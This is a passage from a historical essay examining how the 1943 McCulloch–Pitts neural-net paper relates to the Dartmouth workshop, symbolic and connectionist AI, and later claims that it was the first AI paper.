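3. Neuron nets, and how to arrange hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts.
4. The size of a calculation, which requires a way to measure how efficient a method is.
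5. Self-improvement by machines.
6. Abstractions, and how a machine could form them from sensory data.
7. Randomness and creativity, on the conjecture that creative thinking is competent thinking with some guided randomness added.

In 1955 the organisers mentioned McCulloch and Pitts only under the third of their seven topics, as one of several teams working on it. They credited "considerable theoretical and experimental work" to the British researcher Albert Uttley, Rashevsky and his group, Farley and Clark, "Pitts and McCulloch", Minsky, Rochester and John Holland, and others, but called the results partial and asked for more theory.

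AI's founders may not have had the 1943 paper in mind. It explains how to build a net from a complete formula but hardly discusses how a net could form a concept. The 1947 paper on recognising a shape in any position fits that question better. Pitts's name also comes first both on that paper and in the proposal, though the order of names is slight evidence.

### Four research plans

Each organiser attached a plan for the summer. Shannon proposed two topics. One was how to compute reliably with unreliable parts, in brain models as well as computing machines. The other was developing a series of brain models, each matched to an artificial environment. He noted that people who discussed mechanized intelligence usually thought of proving theorems, writing music or playing chess, and he wanted to start with very simple models and work up to such tasks by easy stages.

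Minsky began with machines that learn by trial and error, like the one he had built in 1951. He thought they would advance only by "painfully slow steps" unless they could form abstractions about both what they sensed and what they did. A machine that paired the two kinds of abstraction could predict how an action would change its situation. It would gradually build an internal model of its environment and try out solutions in the model before acting, which would make its behavior appear imaginative.

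Rochester wanted to make a machine show originality. He adopted Craik's theory that people think with internal models of the world. He suggested that when nobody has solved a problem, the model is slightly wrong, and the thinker has to try unexpected changes to it. Randomness alone would not be enough. If a computer carried out a random instruction once in every 10,000 steps, the result would be chaos, and the program would soon stop. The brain seemed to make more sensible mistakes than a computer. Someone who is half asleep or slightly drunk says things that almost make sense, whereas a faulty computer is as likely to get the first digit of a number wrong as the last.

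Nathaniel Rochester, one of AI's founders, had been simulating nerve nets on IBM's computers, partly to see whether they could supply the right kind of randomness. A year before the workshop, he reported "too many unknown links between the activity of neurons and problem solving" for this approach to work yet. He therefore set the neuron aside for practical reasons and planned to write a program for a limited class of problems that require originality.

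McCarthy's plan was the closest to logic. He argued that trial and error applied directly to sensations and movements would never lead to very complicated behaviour, and that people use language to manage complicated things. Existing logical languages were used either to instruct computers or to formalize parts of mathematics. He hoped to design one that would let a machine make conjectures and refer to its own progress, with arguments as short as they are in English. Yet even his short biography in the proposal lists work on "the relation of a brain model to its environment".

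All four men had therefore worked on models of the brain or planned to, but none of the plans used the logical calculus of 1943. Rochester gave the only references in the document, to Craik's book, Hebb's book, and a paper by the psychologist Karl Lashley on how the brain puts actions in order. The version that *AI Magazine* reprinted in 2006 omits the plans and these references, so its readers see much less of the brain research behind the proposal.

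### *Automata Studies*

The 1943 paper left a much clearer mark on a book that Shannon and McCarthy were editing at the time. Shannon (1956), in *Automata Studies*, collected thirteen papers in three parts, on finite automata, Turing machines and the synthesis of automata. Four of the thirteen build directly on McCulloch–Pitts nets, and they fill the first 125 or so of its 285 pages:

- Kleene contributed a version of his RAND memorandum on the events that nets can recognize.
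- Von Neumann showed how to get reliable results from unreliable units.
- James Culbertson designed robots that could behave in any specified way for a limited lifetime, at the cost of an absurd number of neurons.
- Minsky asked which kinds of unit are enough to build every finite automaton.

Von Neumann's paper shows how useful the simple neuron had become to people who did not study nerves. Suppose that three units are each meant to deliver the same signal, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A further unit with a threshold of two takes a majority vote. It receives a wrong majority only if at least two of the three are wrong, and the chance of that is

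3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8 per cent.

If the voting unit also fails 1 per cent of the time, the final error is about 3.7 per cent. Adding voters at earlier stages cannot bring this below 1 per cent, because the last unit can always fail. Von Neumann got round this by carrying each signal on a bundle of lines and reading it as "yes" if nearly all of them were active. Shannon's first topic for Dartmouth continued this work. In the proposal, he mentioned von Neumann's results and similar ones for relays that he and Edward Moore had reached.

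The remaining nine papers draw little or nothing from the 1943 model. Moore, in the first part, described automata by their states and ignored what they were made of. The four papers on Turing machines include McCarthy's own, which treats solving a problem as finding an input that makes a given machine produce a desired output. One can try every input in order, but this is usually hopeless. The fourth topic in the Dartmouth proposal starts from the same difficulty. The last part has one paper each by Ashby and the British physicist Donald MacKay, and two by Uttley on machines that learn conditioned reflexes by estimating probabilities.

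McCarthy (1987) recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* that many of the submissions "seemed pedestrian to me". According to History of Data Science's *Dartmouth Summer Research Project*, he regretted how little the contributors said about whether computers could be intelligent, beyond simple behaviours. His complaint was about the subject rather than the quality, since Kleene's paper became one of the foundations of theoretical computer science. It was also a little unfair to Ashby, whose paper was called "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier".

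By 1956, the main line of work from McCulloch and Pitts had led to a mathematical theory of automata, which was not what McCarthy wanted. Shannon's *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (1958) describes the field as bordering on logic and Turing machines, on large computers, and on neurophysiology and "the theory of nerve-nets".

### Why "artificial intelligence"?

McCarthy wrote that Shannon had insisted on a modest title for the book and ruled out any phrase that suggested machine intelligence. McCarthy wanted to "nail the flag to the mast" for the summer project, so he chose "artificial intelligence". He vaguely remembered coming across the phrase before, but nobody had found an earlier use.

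He gave a second reason in a book review in the late 1980s. According to Wikiwand, he wanted to keep away from cybernetics, which concentrated on analogue feedback, and to avoid having to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

Both explanations date from more than thirty years after the event. The proposal does not explain the name or mention Wiener or cybernetics. McCarthy warned in 1987 that he was relying on memory and had not looked at any documents. He got some details wrong, remembering a request to the foundation for $15,000 instead of $13,500 and believing that Oliver Selfridge had signed the proposal. Motives are easier to remember than sums of money, but also easier to improve in hindsight, especially after AI and cybernetics had become separate fields.

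Even if McCarthy remembered his motives correctly, we can infer little from them about the 1943 paper. Its neurons are on-off devices that update in equal time steps, so an objection to analogue feedback does not apply to them. The new name did not exclude nerve nets either. A mailing list that McCarthy compiled after the workshop, now attached to copies of the proposal, defines the problem as making a machine behave, by any method, in ways that people would call intelligent in a human.

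The list has forty-seven names, including McCulloch, Ashby, MacKay, Farley and Wiener's collaborator Bigelow, but not Wiener or Pitts. Von Neumann is missing too, even though McCarthy named him in 1987 among the scientists whose interest had encouraged McCarthy to plan the workshop, so Wiener's absence need not have been a snub.

### What seven founders took

Two of the organisers, Rochester and Minsky, took part in a symposium with McCulloch and Pitts in March 1955, five months before the proposal. History of Information's *The Design of Machines to Simulate the Behavior of the Human Brain* (2014) describes the event, which radio engineers held in New York. McCulloch and Rochester sat on the panel of four, and Minsky and Pitts were among the invited questioners. McCulloch opened by arguing that because brains exist, a machine that handles information as they do must be possible in theory.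 The Dartmouth conjecture goes further, because the existence of a working brain does not prove that anyone can describe how it works.

The table compares the four organisers with Newell, Simon and Selfridge, who all took part in the workshop.

| Founder | Link with McCulloch and Pitts by 1956 | What he took from the 1943 model |
|---|---|---|
| Minsky | Doctoral thesis on neural nets; questioner at the 1955 symposium | The nets themselves, as a subject for theorems |
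| Shannon | Co-editor of *Automata Studies* | A problem about unreliable parts, largely through von Neumann |
| Rochester | On the 1955 panel with McCulloch | The general idea of simulating neurons, though he was testing Hebb's theory |
| McCarthy | Co-editor of *Automata Studies*; named both men in the proposal | Little, since he worked with Turing machines and language |
| Selfridge | Close friend of Pitts; studied with Wiener | Probably an interest in recognising patterns, which fits the 1947 paper better |
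| Simon | Studied with Rashevsky | Nothing visible in the Logic Theorist |
| Newell | Indirect, through Selfridge | Nothing visible in the Logic Theorist |

Of AI's founders, Minsky drew most on the 1943 paper. His doctoral thesis at Princeton was called "Neural Nets and the Brain Model Problem", and according to the Dartmouth proposal it included results on learning and on random nets. McCulloch and Pitts had no theory of either, so Minsky extended their model well beyond what they had proved.

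McCarthy's debt to the 1943 paper is harder to judge. He became interested in machine intelligence in 1949 as a graduate student at the California Institute of Technology, which had hosted the Hixon Symposium the year before. He later traced his interest to that meeting, where von Neumann discussed the paper. That would make McCulloch and Pitts part of what first drew him in. But by his own account he did not think much about using computers until 1955, when a summer job with Rochester's group at IBM led him to take up AI full-time. From then on he wrote programs and designed programming languages.

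Simon's training with Rashevsky brought him close to the 1943 paper, but there is no sign that he used it. The historian Thomas Haigh reports in *Conjoined Twins*, published in Communications of the ACM, that Simon first learned about computers from Edmund Berkeley's popular book *Giant Brains* and built a small logic machine from a mail-order kit. Berkeley treated brains and switching circuits as the same kind of thing, so a simplified version of McCulloch and Pitts's idea may have reached Simon through him. If it did, Simon had dropped it by 1958, when he, Newell and Shaw stated that they were not comparing computers with brains, or relays with synapses. Their theory described thinking as a program, and they left open how nerves might run it.

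### What citations can show

The proposal mentions "Pitts and McCulloch", but nothing else in it depends on them, so the mention shows at most a familiarity with their work. Kleene's paper defined its problem in terms of their nets, and without the 1943 paper he would have needed another starting point.

A missing citation is even weaker evidence. The proposal does not cite Turing's papers either, although it mentions Turing machines and its first topic relies on his central result. By 1955 the idea of a neuron as a logical switch was widely known. An engineer could learn it from von Neumann's EDVAC report or from Berkeley, and would have had as little reason to cite McCulloch and Pitts as to cite Boole.

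People can also influence each other without leaving any trace in print. Husbands and Holland found that McCulloch sometimes influenced British scientists only indirectly, for instance by making pivotal visits possible. Selfridge may be an American example. He knew Pitts well, and his talk on pattern recognition drew Newell to intelligent machines. Pitts is therefore connected, through Selfridge and Newell, to the Logic Theorist, although that program seems to owe the least to the 1943 paper.

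But a chain like this one links almost any two scientists in a small community, so we also need to ask what the later researcher would have done differently without the earlier work. Kleene's and Minsky's theorems about nets would have had no subject. Without Selfridge's talk, Newell might have stayed in organisational science a while longer. The Logic Theorist would have used the same methods of substitution, detachment and chaining even if nobody had ever compared a neuron to a proposition.

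### A break with cybernetics, or a new name for it?

Those who see a break can point to the field's name, to McCarthy's explanation of it and to what came out of the workshop. Mitchell, in *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, writes that the meeting did not produce the advances its organisers had hoped for, but did distinguish the new field from several related ones. The working programs and direct results that McCarthy recalled did not involve nerve nets. He remembered only two groups arriving with results from working programs: Newell, Shaw and Simon, and Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose program learned to play checkers. The direct results he could remember were a geometry theorem prover, which Herbert Gelernter wrote at IBM following a suggestion from Minsky, and the programming language Lisp, for which McCarthy borrowed the idea of list processing from the Logic Theorist's programmers.

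Haigh adds that Berkeley considered any machine a mechanical brain if it handled information and controlled its own sequence of operations, while the founders of AI counted only certain difficult activities as thought, such as learning, using language and forming concepts. Simon believed that a computer was thinking when it proved a theorem but not when it processed a payroll. Haigh calls this a retreat from the idea that every digital computer already thinks. Here the founders of AI disagreed with people who had drawn the largest conclusions from the likeness between neurons and switches.

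The case for continuity rests on the people and the money. Ashby, Bigelow and McCulloch are all on Solomonoff's list of those who attended the Dartmouth workshop. The Rockefeller Foundation had paid for Wiener's work with Rosenblueth, and Morison, its director of biological and medical research, handled McCarthy's request. Weaver, who had once based his hopes for machine translation on the work of McCulloch and Pitts, was cautious and left the decision to Morison. In a letter of November 30, 1955, quoted by the Rockefeller Archive Center, Morison offered $7,500 for five weeks. He called the grant "a modest gamble" and the subject "this new field of mathematical models for thought", a phrase McCulloch could have used for his work with Pitts.

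In *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2011), the historian Ronald Kline used unpublished archives to trace the origins of the Dartmouth workshop. He describes the relationships among cybernetics, automata studies and AI in the 1950s as complex, which is hard to reconcile with a clean break in 1956. The organisers' careers support this view, since the same person could belong to all three fields. In the summer of 1955, Shannon and McCarthy were editing a book on automata and planning a project on AI, and Minsky was contributing to both.

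The documents of 1955 suggest that AI continued earlier research, apart from its name and McCarthy's plan for a language. Haigh argues that AI first absorbed existing research, including work on neural networks, and that its leaders drew firm boundaries against cybernetics and automata studies only in the 1960s, as they built up laboratories within computer science. He cites an analysis of citations which found that connectionist work was more prominent than symbolic work from the 1950s into the early 1960s, and fell far behind only in the 1970s and 1980s.

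## How AI came to claim the paper as its own

Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) surveyed the field five years after the Dartmouth workshop and did not cite the 1943 paper. Its 95 references did include the frog study, an essay by McCulloch on free will, and the 1947 paper on recognising shapes, which Minsky called "pioneering". He explained its averaging method in some detail but doubted that it had many practical uses. More recent programs avoided the problem by testing for properties that do not depend on size or position, such as the number of separate parts in a picture.

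Minsky's subject partly explains the omission. He was writing about heuristic programs and said he had no space for most models based on the brain. But he also distinguished research on "nets", which asked how far one could get with "a small initial endowment", from "artificial intelligence", which used everything people knew to build the most powerful systems they could. He expected brain-like systems with little built-in structure would "never threaten to compete" with deliberately designed ones at solving problems. By this definition, a paper about nets could hardly be the first work in AI.

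In his *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition of the Early MIT Artificial Intelligence Memos*, Minsky recalled that his group's strategy had been "to be unscholarly". They assumed that whatever they did was probably new, so they saw little need to review the literature.

In 1965 MIT Press published McCulloch's essays as *Embodiments of Mind*. Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky, wrote the introduction, in which he paired the 1943 paper with a paper about purpose by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. He wrote that the publication of the two papers "could well be taken as the birth of explicit cybernetics" (Papert, 1965), and did not mention AI.

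Papert thought the paper's main achievement was mathematical. It revealed a kind of computation that exists because a net is finite, and that lies between simple Boolean functions and everything a Turing machine can do. He also corrected a common misreading, which von Neumann had helped to spread, that McCulloch and Pitts had proved a net can realize whatever anyone can completely describe. A net without circles is enough if the description is a full list of cases, but a description that can use any mathematical means may need a Turing machine.

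Pamela McCorduck interviewed many of AI's founders for *Machines Who Think* (1979), an early full-length history of the field. She covered McCulloch and Pitts in a chapter called "Meat Machines", along with self-organizing systems and the perceptron. According to the book's table of contents, the chapter deals partly with failed attempts to equate the on-off logic of computers with that of neurons. So in 1979 a historian sympathetic to AI could present the paper as early work in a line of research that had not succeeded.

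### The perceptron dispute

Minsky contributed much to that impression of failure. In his survey he complained that perceptrons, with their simple and random connections, could probably never learn to recognise "the class of figures having two separated parts". He and Papert proved a version of this in their book *Perceptrons* (1969).

Their argument is closely related to the one about exclusive-or. Suppose each intermediate unit of a perceptron receives input from only a small area of the picture, and the response unit adds up the intermediate units' weighted signals. The picture shows four long parallel wires, numbered 1 to 4. At each end, the wires join in one of two patterns: 1 to 2 and 3 to 4, or 1 to 4 and 2 to 3.

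| Left end | Right end | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2, 3–4 | 1–2, 3–4 | Two separate loops |
| 1–4, 2–3 | 1–2, 3–4 | One loop |
| 1–2, 3–4 | 1–4, 2–3 | One loop |
| 1–4, 2–3 | 1–4, 2–3 | Two separate loops |

No intermediate unit receives input from both ends, so the amount each end adds to the total doesn't depend on the other end. To recognise a single loop, the response unit needs a total of at least θ for both one-loop pictures and less than θ for the other two. The totals for the one-loop pictures must therefore sum to at least 2θ, and the totals for the other two to less than 2θ. This is impossible because each pair of pictures contains each end pattern exactly once, which makes the two sums equal.

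The theorem concerns machines that adjust only their last layer of connections. Nobody at the time had a good way to train the earlier layers, and Minsky and Papert reported an "intuitive judgment" that extending the perceptron to more layers would be sterile. The theorem does not limit the nets of 1943, because their designer can add as many stages as the task needs.

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) that the usual story, in which their book ended research on neural networks, exaggerates what the book proved. He also argued that the story helped to establish symbolic AI as the legitimate approach. Minsky's survey supports part of this, since he had dismissed minimal nets as competitors eight years before the book appeared.

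Through these years the 1943 paper kept a secure place in automata theory. Minsky's textbook *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967) used McCulloch–Pitts neurons to introduce finite automata, so students of computing could know the model well without thinking of it as AI.

### The revival of the 1980s

The American physicist John Hopfield described a network in 1982 that stores memories as stable patterns of activity, and compared its two-state units to those of McCulloch and Pitts. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, a method of training networks with several layers by calculating how much each connection contributed to the final error. Researchers now had a reason to cite the 1943 paper as the start of a successful line of work.

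But backpropagation does not work with the paper's on-off unit, because a small change in a weight usually has no effect on whether the unit fires, and occasionally switches it completely. Minsky had called this difficulty the "mesa phenomenon" in 1961, after flat-topped hills on which a climber cannot tell which way is up. Rumelhart and his colleagues instead used units whose output rises smoothly, so that every small change in a weight makes a small difference to the output.

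The revival also led people to argue about the field's past. *Artificial Intelligence* (1988), a special issue of *Daedalus*, included several essays on neural nets. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) wrote that the excitement had exposed different ways of thinking in "what has generally been presented as a unified field". He told the history as a fairy tale in which cybernetics had two daughters. One built models out of simplified neurons and the other out of computer programs, and they got on well until a rich patron, the US defence research agency, arrived.

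In the same year, James Anderson and Edward Rosenfeld reprinted the 1943 paper near the front of *Neurocomputing*, a large collection of classic papers on neural networks, after an extract from the psychologist William James. MIT Press also reissued *Embodiments of Mind*. Piccinini notes that by 2004 authors often cited the paper as the starting point of neural-network research.

Citation studies help only a little in explaining how AI came to claim the 1943 paper. For *Neurons Spike Back* (2018), Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières searched a database of scientific publications for terms typical of connectionist and symbolic AI, such as "perceptron" and "expert system", and compared the numbers over time. They also mapped which authors are often cited together in AI papers. Their results trace the decline and return of connectionism as a whole, but do not show what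 people cited the 1943 paper for. That would require reading the sentences that cite it.

### "The first AI paper"

The strongest claims for the paper date from just after the revival, and several came from McCulloch's friends. In the 1989 *Introduction to Volume I* of McCulloch's collected works, Lettvin called the theory "certainly wrong", as Niels Bohr's early model of the atom was, but also "the foundation for the field called Artificial Intelligence". He believed that AI researchers had set out to realize the theory's ideas in programs. That is hard to reconcile with the Logic Theorist, which shows no trace of the theory.

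Two other contributors to the collected works described McCulloch's contribution to the field more carefully. The mathematician Cowan, who had worked with him, credited him and Pitts with laying the foundations of AI research and of much of automata theory. Mallory Selfridge, in *W.S. McCulloch and the Foundations of AI*, called McCulloch "one of the founders" because he had asked important questions and given examples of what the answers might look like.

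Oliver Selfridge went further in his 1993 essay "The Gardens of Learning" (*AI Magazine*, Vol. 14 No. 2), where he called the 1943 paper the first AI paper. His opinion carries weight because he took part in the Dartmouth workshop, but he was also a close friend of Pitts and was writing almost forty years after the workshop. In *An Interview with Oliver Selfridge*, he said more modestly that the "very important" paper had shown "how a neural net could do computations".

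Most students met the claim in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook in which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig (1995) wrote that McCulloch and Pitts did the "first work that is now generally recognized as AI". The word "now" makes this a statement about opinion in the 1990s, and that qualification is lost when readers shorten the sentence to "the first work in AI". Russell and Norvig did not say that McCulloch and Pitts meant to found a field, or that the founders of AI built on their paper.

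### Boden's common ancestor

Russell and Norvig also wrote that the paper was arguably the forerunner of both the logical and the connectionist traditions. The British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden has made the fullest case for this view. She placed the paper first in her anthology *The Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (1990), ahead of Turing's paper on the imitation game, and returned to the argument in her history *Mind as Machine* (2006).

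Boden argues that McCulloch and Pitts joined together Turing's theory of computation, propositional logic and the physiology of the neuron. Readers who cared most about logic and computation could ask what a mind computes and ignore the cells that do it, which led to symbolic AI. Those more interested in the cells could study what networks do, which led to connectionism, and the two camps became rivals only later.

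There is good evidence that connectionism took its model neurons from the paper, though it did not take the paper's logic. Rosenblatt used nets of threshold units, but he wrote in 1958 that symbolic logic was poorly suited to describing systems whose wiring is known only in outline, and he used probability theory instead. Connectionists took their ideas about learning mainly from Hebb and from Rosenblatt himself.

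Symbolic AI resembles the 1943 paper in its use of logic, partly because both drew on the same earlier books. Newell and Simon took their logic directly from *Principia Mathematica*, and McCarthy started from Turing machines. In a 1988 essay in *Daedalus*, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus traced symbolic AI to rationalist philosophy and neural networks to Hebb, and neither of these separate ancestries depends on the 1943 paper.

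Minsky's career is the best evidence for Boden's argument. He wrote his thesis on neural nets and then became a leader of symbolic AI, so at least one founder of the symbolic approach started from McCulloch and Pitts. Yet by 1961 he was presenting the two kinds of research as different in both aims and methods. Boden's argument accounts well for which ideas the paper contained, but less well for where symbolic AI got them.

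### The Nobel Prize and a rival history

In 2024 Hopfield and Hinton received the Nobel Prize in Physics for work that enabled machine learning with artificial neural networks. A short passage near the start of the Nobel committee's scientific background document describes McCulloch and Pitts's neuron, which forms a "weighted sum of binary incoming signals", and calls their work a point of departure for later research on biological and artificial networks.

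The second statement is fair, but the first describes the later weighted unit rather than the 1943 neuron, which had absolute inhibition. The weighted unit leads more naturally to Hopfield and Hinton, whose networks store what they learn in their weights. Dehghani also places the paper at the start of a line that runs through Rosenblatt to Hopfield, but notes that Hopfield's network has an energy that falls as the network settles, while the 1943 nets generally have no such energy.

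Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist known for his work on recurrent networks, rejects the usual starting point. In *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022), he traced neural networks to the method of least squares, which Adrien-Marie Legendre published in 1805 and Carl Friedrich Gauss said he had used earlier. The method fits a formula to data by making the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. For example, the formula y = wx should give 2 when x is 1 and 3 when x is 2. No single w does both, and the best compromise is

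w = (1 × 2 + 2 × 3) ÷ (1² + 2²) = 1.6.

This is the same calculation as training a network that has one input, one weight and no threshold. Schmidhuber similarly counts the Ising model of the 1920s as the first recurrent network, although it did not learn. It is a model of magnetism in which each tiny magnet points up or down under the influence of its neighbours. He also mentions that McCulloch and Pitts discussed other recurrent networks that did not learn. After the Nobel announcement, he complained that the committee had overlooked Shun'ichi Amari, who published a learning version of the Ising network in 1972.

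Schmidhuber's history is useful because it separates priority from fame. But he decides priority by comparing mathematics, and by that standard fitting an astronomical orbit counts as training a neural network. Unlike Gauss and Legendre, McCulloch and Pitts asked what a network of cells could compute. Schmidhuber's list is more useful for finding out when a formula first appeared than for finding out who learned from whom.

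### What later accounts leave out and add

Recent authors do not agree on a starting point either. Buchanan and colleagues begin their 2026 textbook with Wiener. Dehghani, also writing in 2026, begins with McCulloch and Pitts, and reads their papers of 1943 and 1947 and the frog study as parts of one research programme. In *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*, David Poole and Alan Mackworth discuss checkers programs and the Logic Theorist before the 1943 paper, which they introduce as part of early work on learning in neural networks.

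The table compares the paper with some of these accounts.

| Subject | The 1943 paper | Later accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Rashevsky's group | Pitts belonged to it, and its journal published the paper | Russell and Norvig left Rashevsky out in 1995 but credited him in their 2020 edition. Olshausen and Hillar and Dehghani include him |
| Psychiatry | McCulloch was a professor of psychiatry, and the last section discusses mental illness | Many accounts keep only his job title or call him a neurophysiologist |
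| Absolute inhibition | One inhibitory input stops a neuron from firing | Russell and Norvig mention only stimulation, and the Nobel committee substitutes a weighted sum. Dehghani keeps the original rule |
| Learning and adjustable weights | The connections are fixed, and there is no learning rule | Poole and Mackworth group the paper with work on learning |
| Turing machines | An unproved remark about nets with a tape | Russell and Norvig write that some network could compute any computable function. A history column in Communications of the ACM repeats the supposed equivalence |

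Textbook accounts mostly change the paper in ways that make it look less like biology, by leaving out psychiatry and Rashevsky, or more like current AI, by adding weights and learning. A one-paragraph summary has to leave things out, and readers don't need to know about Rashevsky to train a network. Kay called the paper a classic "often cited but seldom read", which would help to explain why such changes survive from one account to the next.

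### Do origin stories lend authority?

Ali and colleagues object to what they call "conventional origin myths", such as the claims that AI began at Dartmouth in 1956 or with Turing in 1950. They do not discuss 1943. They ask which histories explain why people group so many different systems under one name, rather than where AI began. They distinguish critical histories from histories by practitioners, in which they include Boden's and Russell and Norvig's. In their view, focusing on a small academic elite hides the labour, management and state power that AI depends on.

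Jansen (2002), in *What Was Artificial Intelligence?*, studied the stories that AI scientists have told one another and the public, and thought that in them the scientists reveal "a great deal about themselves". The same can be said of the story that AI began with the 1943 paper. By tracing itself to a theory of the brain, AI can claim a connection with both neuroscience and mathematical logic, and look older than the grant proposal that gave it a name.

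Minsky gave some evidence that references can confer this kind of standing. In an interview for Web of Stories, he recalled that his 1961 survey established the field as "pretty serious" because it had 300 references. The survey lists 95, so he may have been thinking of the longer bibliography he published separately that year. But he made the field look serious without citing the 1943 paper, and nobody has shown that AI gained money or power by adopting it later. By 1995 the field already had laboratories, journals and decades of funding.

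A good reply to the critics is that a field may rightly name an ancestor it recognised late. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866, but biologists took little notice until 1900. The word "geneticist" did not exist when he published, but historians of genetics still begin with him because he found regularities that the later science depends on. Several fields can also share an ancestor. Abraham notes that scholars treat the 1943 paper as a landmark for cybernetics and cognitive science as well as for AI, and the Santa Fe Institute has included it among the foundational papers of complexity science.

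The comparison with Mendel best supports the claim of neural-network researchers, who still use threshold units and nets in modified form. It gives less support to symbolic AI, which would have had its logic without the paper. It also doesn't excuse mistakes about what McCulloch and Pitts did. Crediting them with adjustable weights is wrong, just as it would be wrong to credit Mendel with discovering DNA, however much genetics owes him.
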